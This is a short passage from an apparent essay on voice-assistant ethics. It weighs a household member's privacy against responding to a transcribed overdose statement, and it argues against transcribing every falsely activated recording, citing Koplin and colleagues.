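A small change to the sentence reverses the answer. If he says, "Alex, I've taken all the heart pills", there may be only minutes to help him. An assistant that has already transcribed this should ask at once whether he needs an ambulance, and a human reviewer who comes across it should have somebody to report it to. The maker can no longer claim ignorance, because it has the transcript. His privacy still matters, but much less than his life, and a question spoken in the kitchen does him little harm even if the recogniser misheard him.

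The chance of missing an overdose doesn't mean the server should transcribe every sound it rejects. That would turn each false activation into a search of the household's conversation. Koplin and colleagues argue for looking whenever it takes little effort, but they leave out most of the search's downsides for the people in the room.
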